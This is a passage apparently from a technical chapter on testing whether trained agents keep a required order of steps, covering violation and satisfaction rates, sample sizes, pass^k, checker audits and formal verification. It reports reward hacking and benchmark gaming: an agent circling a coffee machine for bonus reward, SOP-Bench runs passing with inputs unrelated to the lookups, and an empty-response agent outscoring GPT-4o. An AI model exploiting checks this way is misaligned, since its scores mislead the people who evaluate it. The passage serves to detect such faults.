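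Stopping an agent midway can also do harm outside the run. Elkoussy and Perez warn that it may leave a transaction half done, which could not happen with their arithmetic tools. Suppose an agent moves a passenger to another flight by cancelling the old reservation and then booking a new one. If the shield blocks the booking because the passenger has not confirmed the payment method, the passenger is left without a flight. Blocking the booking was correct under the rule, but the rule should have applied before the cancellation.

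The designer can move the check to before the first step that the agent cannot undo:

¬cancel W (payment confirmed ∧ seat held).

The shield then stops the agent while the old reservation still exists. Some failures cannot be predicted, such as the airline's system going down between the two calls, so the software also needs a way to reverse the first step or hand the case to a person.

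## Testing whether a trained agent keeps the order

Whatever method the designer uses, someone has to measure how often the trained agent keeps the order, and the training reward is a poor measure of this. In the earlier office example, a bonus of 0.2 for every visit to the coffee machine makes circling there more rewarding than delivering the coffee, so the training reward would rise steadily while the agent learned never to deliver.

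Different reward designs also have different scales, so a return of 50 under one cannot be compared with a return of 3 under another. Berducci and colleagues therefore judged all their agents by a score not used in training.

### Three rates to report

A tester can ask two questions about each run: whether the agent broke the required order, and whether it completed the task. The answers give three rates:

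- The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent took a step too early.
- The completion rate is the share of runs in which it finished the task, in whatever order.
- The satisfaction rate is the share of runs that satisfy the whole specification. It estimates the satisfaction probability.

The completion rate and the violation rate do not determine the satisfaction rate for ordered completion. If an agent completes 90% of runs and breaks the order in 10%, its satisfaction rate can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how many of the runs with violations are also unfinished.

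Agents with nearly the same satisfaction rate can fail in different ways. In one test by Berducci and colleagues, a simulated car had to complete a lap without hitting a wall. Agents trained on an expert's hand-written reward succeeded in 74% of runs, and agents trained on the researchers' hierarchical potential succeeded in 73%. But the first group crashed in 26% of runs and the second in only 3%. The second group's other failures were unfinished laps.

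Completion rate alone can also rank agents wrongly. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, Mistral-Large-3 completed 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%. When Cao and colleagues counted only the completed runs without a violation, the rates fell to 16% for Mistral-Large-3 and 27% for Kimi-K2-Thinking. These violations include more than steps taken out of order.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent keeps the order in all of 300 test runs. If its true violation rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After n clean runs, the upper limit is

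1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, and lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A single violation in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work, so repeating one conversation 300 times would be weak evidence of how the agent handles other customers.

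Satisfaction rates have wider margins of error. If 240 of 300 runs satisfy the specification, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) ≈ 4.5 percentage points.

If a second agent satisfies it in 255 of 300 runs, or 85%, the difference of 5 points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the test is too small to show which agent is better.

Long procedures need very reliable stages. An agent that completes each of ten stages 95% of the time completes all ten in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of runs if the failures are independent. To reach 95% overall, it would need about 99.5% at each stage. If the failures aren't independent, the overall rate could be anywhere from 50%, if every failure falls in a different run, to 95%, if the same runs fail at every stage. Multiplying the stage rates gives the exact overall rate when the tester measures each stage only in runs that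 completed all the earlier ones. Counting complete runs is simpler, but the separate rates help locate the weak stage.

A company may also need the agent to handle the same request correctly every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure this. It is the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

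Raising the average success rate to the power k does not give pass^k, because some tasks are harder than others. Anand and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini, without a shield, five times on each of 43 tasks. It succeeded in 71% of runs. It solved 49% of the tasks all five times, so its pass^5 was 49%, while 0.71⁵ is about 18%. It never solved 5% of the tasks, and it solved the rest only sometimes.

### A fair comparison

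An experimenter who wants to know whether a specification trains better agents than a hand-written reward should change only the reward:

1. Both agents act in the same environment and receive the same observations, including the same memory of completed steps. Otherwise the experiment may only measure the value of memory.
2. Both use the same learning algorithm and the same number of environment steps. Trial runs for adjusting bonuses count towards this budget, and so do runs for training detectors.
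3. The experimenter trains each agent several times with different random seeds, since one lucky attempt can reverse the result.
4. One checker judges all the final policies on new starting conditions. Neither agent receives the checker's verdicts during training.

The specification used in training should not also be used as the checker. If the designer wants precedence but writes the sequence formula by mistake, a checker built from the same formula will accept steps that the agent learned to take too early. It is safer for a second person to write the checker from the original description of the task.

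### Head-to-head results

Berducci and colleagues used nearly this design. They trained agents on five simulated tasks with one learning algorithm and ten random seeds. Within each task, every reward got the same training budget, which ranged from one to three million steps depending on the task. They then tested each trained policy in 50 random episodes. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent stayed safe and reached its target. The middle column is for agents rewarded with the robustness score of a single temporal-logic formula.

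| Task | Expert's reward | Formula's score | Hierarchical potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a lap | 74% | 32% | 73% |
| Follow another car | 97% | 12% | 99% |
| Land a spacecraft beside an obstacle | 72% | 0% | 91% |
| Walk on flat ground | 99% | 45% | 96% |
| Walk over holes and obstacles | 29% | 0% | 85% |

The hierarchical potential did far better than the expert's reward on two tasks and about as well on the other three, while the formula's score did worse than the expert's reward on all five. Berducci and colleagues explain that when one formula combines many requirements, a dominant requirement can hide the others. Stating the task formally therefore doesn't help if the statement is poorly converted into a reward.

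The experiment's design favours the potential in two ways. The checker uses the same conditions as the potential, and experts designed the original reward for the standard landing environment, without the obstacle that the experiment added. More training might also have narrowed the gap.

In Adalat and Belardinelli's comparison, hand-written rewards came first in nine of 12 environments. In Island Navigation, a small grid world for testing safety, agents scored 97% for task completion with the hand-written reward and 77% with the graded monitor. In the paper's version of the lunar lander, the scores were 57% and 46%. In Taxi, the task with the clearest order of steps, agents trained with either monitor settled on worse policies than those trained with the hand-written reward.

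The study withheld the completion score from the agents, but the score was not independent of the monitors. For the pole on a cart, it is the average of the two quantities that the graded monitor uses to compute rewards. The hand-written reward still scored 45% on this task, against 33% for the monitor, so the choice of score does not explain the hand-written reward's lead. Some hand-written rewards used information that the monitors left out, which may explain part of their lead.

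Neither study settles the question for ordered tasks, because the first study's requirements don't specify an order in time and the Taxi environment enforces the order itself. A better test would use a task like the office one, where the agent can arrive without the coffee, and would give both agents a "has coffee" bit.

### Testing the checker

Short test traces with known verdicts can reveal errors in the checker as well as in the formula. It is easy to make incorrect traces from a correct one by swapping two steps, deleting a step or changing an argument. The checker should accept the original and reject each altered trace that breaks the procedure.

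Anand and colleagues found a fault in SOP-Bench that a changed argument would have exposed. SOP-Bench is a different benchmark from the SOPBench in the previous section. In SOP-Bench's patient-intake tasks, the agent looks up facts such as whether a patient's insurance is valid, then passes the results to a registration tool. The simulated tool ignores these inputs and always returns the stored correct answer. The evaluator checks only what the tools return, so an agent can look up the insurance status, register the patient with a different one, and pass.

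Over five runs of 35 tasks, 68% of the runs counted as successful for Qwen3 and 48% of those for Llama 3.1 contained a registration whose inputs did not match the lookups. The calls came in the right order, but the lookups had no effect on the registration. Anand and colleagues left the benchmark out of their main results.

Other runs pass only because the agent did nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks. It scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, so the correct result is an unchanged database. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer in the same benchmark sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation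 in the same message. The agent then never carried out the action, but some of these runs still counted as successes.

A tester can look for such faults by running two simple programs through the whole evaluation: one that does nothing, which should fail every task that requires an action, and one that follows a script known to be correct, which should pass every time. Zhu and colleagues recommend including the scripted program. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that in seven, a positive result did not reliably mean the agent had succeeded. On one of the ten, an agent could score 100% without solving any task.

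A rule can hold vacuously, as precedence does for an agent that never opens a record. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to its charging station and, with no other goal, can satisfy the rule by staying there permanently. The tester should therefore report how many runs tested the rule. If the agent opened a record in only 40 of 300 runs and never broke the rule, the violation rate among runs where it opens a record could still be as high as about 7%, although the limit over all runs is 1%.

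The detectors need to be checked separately by hand, because even a correct rule gives wrong verdicts when the labels are wrong. Cao and colleagues read 150 randomly chosen findings of their language-model judge and confirmed 134. They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had classed as successes with violations, and agreed in 94 to 95% of cases, depending on the model that produced the run. In both audits they checked only violations the judge had reported, so the results do not show how many it missed.

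To estimate how many violations a detector missed, the tester has to read some of the runs that passed. Suppose the detector flags 30 of 300 runs, and a person confirms violations in 27. The person then reads 100 of the other 270 runs and finds two missed violations, which suggests about five among all 270. The corrected violation rate is about 32 in 300, or 11%. Even if the person had found no violations in those 100 runs, up to 3% of the 270, or about eight runs, could still contain one.

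The results of an audit on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Anand and colleagues tried eight language models as the detector in MENTOR, with Qwen3 as the agent. On one set of tasks, pass^3 was 80% with labels from GPT-4.1 but only 2 to 7% with labels from five open-weight models that had no extra training as detectors. On the retail tasks, the same five gave 35 to 44%, no worse than GPT-4.1's 35%, so a trial on those tasks alone would not have revealed the gap.

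### What formal verification can add

Tests estimate how often the agent keeps the order from a sample of runs, while formal verification uses a model of the environment to check every run the model allows. Jothimurugan and colleagues treat verification as a separate problem from training with specifications, and it can be applied just as well to a policy trained on a hand-written reward.

For a small MDP with known transition probabilities, a program called a model checker can calculate the satisfaction probability exactly. Suppose a trained robot without coffee has, at each step, a 0.90 chance of getting coffee and a 0.02 chance of breaking a decoration. With coffee, it has a 0.95 chance of delivering it and a 0.01 chance of breaking a decoration. Otherwise its situation stays the same. If x₀ and x₁ are the probabilities of eventual success without and with coffee, then

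x₁ = 0.95 + 0.04x₁
x₀ = 0.90x₁ + 0.08x₀.

The solution is x₁ ≈ 0.990 and x₀ ≈ 0.968, so the robot satisfies the specification in 96.8% of runs. The same method can detect a violation that occurs with probability 10⁻⁸, whereas testing would need about 300 million runs without a violation to rule out one that rare.

The result is only as reliable as the model, and models quickly become too large. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the environment give about a million states, forty give about a trillion, and the automaton multiplies these numbers further. Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most robot tasks to assume that a model with separate, countable states can represent the environment faithfully.

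Reachability analysis works with continuous positions and speeds. Starting from a set of initial states, it calculates a set that contains every state the robot could reach when controlled by its neural network. If that set doesn't overlap a forbidden region, the robot cannot enter the region from any of those initial states. To verify "never b before a", the analysis has to show that the robot cannot enter region b while the automaton is in a state where a has not yet occurred.

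The calculated set is usually larger than the true one, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose a robot starts between 0 and 1 on a line, and its network always moves it halfway back to 0, so it never goes below 0. An analysis that considers the network separately uses only the range of the first move, which is −0.5 to 0. Adding this to the starting range gives positions from −0.5 to 1 after one step, and repeating the calculation gives −1 to 1.25 after two. If there is a forbidden region at −0.8, the analysis cannot prove that the robot avoids it. Some newer tools reduce the error by approximating the network with a polynomial, which preserves the link between the robot's position and its move.

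According to Manganaris and colleagues, methods that calculate reachable sets in this way need highly accurate models without randomness, and have mostly succeeded in small simulations of quadrotors and simplified cars. Many tools accept only fairly shallow networks of simple types. Work on transformers, the type of network behind language models, has only begun. For a tool-calling agent, verifying the shield is more practical, because the automaton for a rule such as "authenticate first" has only a few states.

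When a tester cannot prove that an agent always meets the specification, they can use falsification, a search for starting conditions that lead the agent to violate it. A single violation proves that the agent can fail, and the designer can use that run as a test case for later versions. If the search finds no violations, the agent may still fail under conditions the search did not try. Runs found this way do not belong in the violation rate, because the tester searched for failures and counting them would overstate how often the agent fails in normal use.
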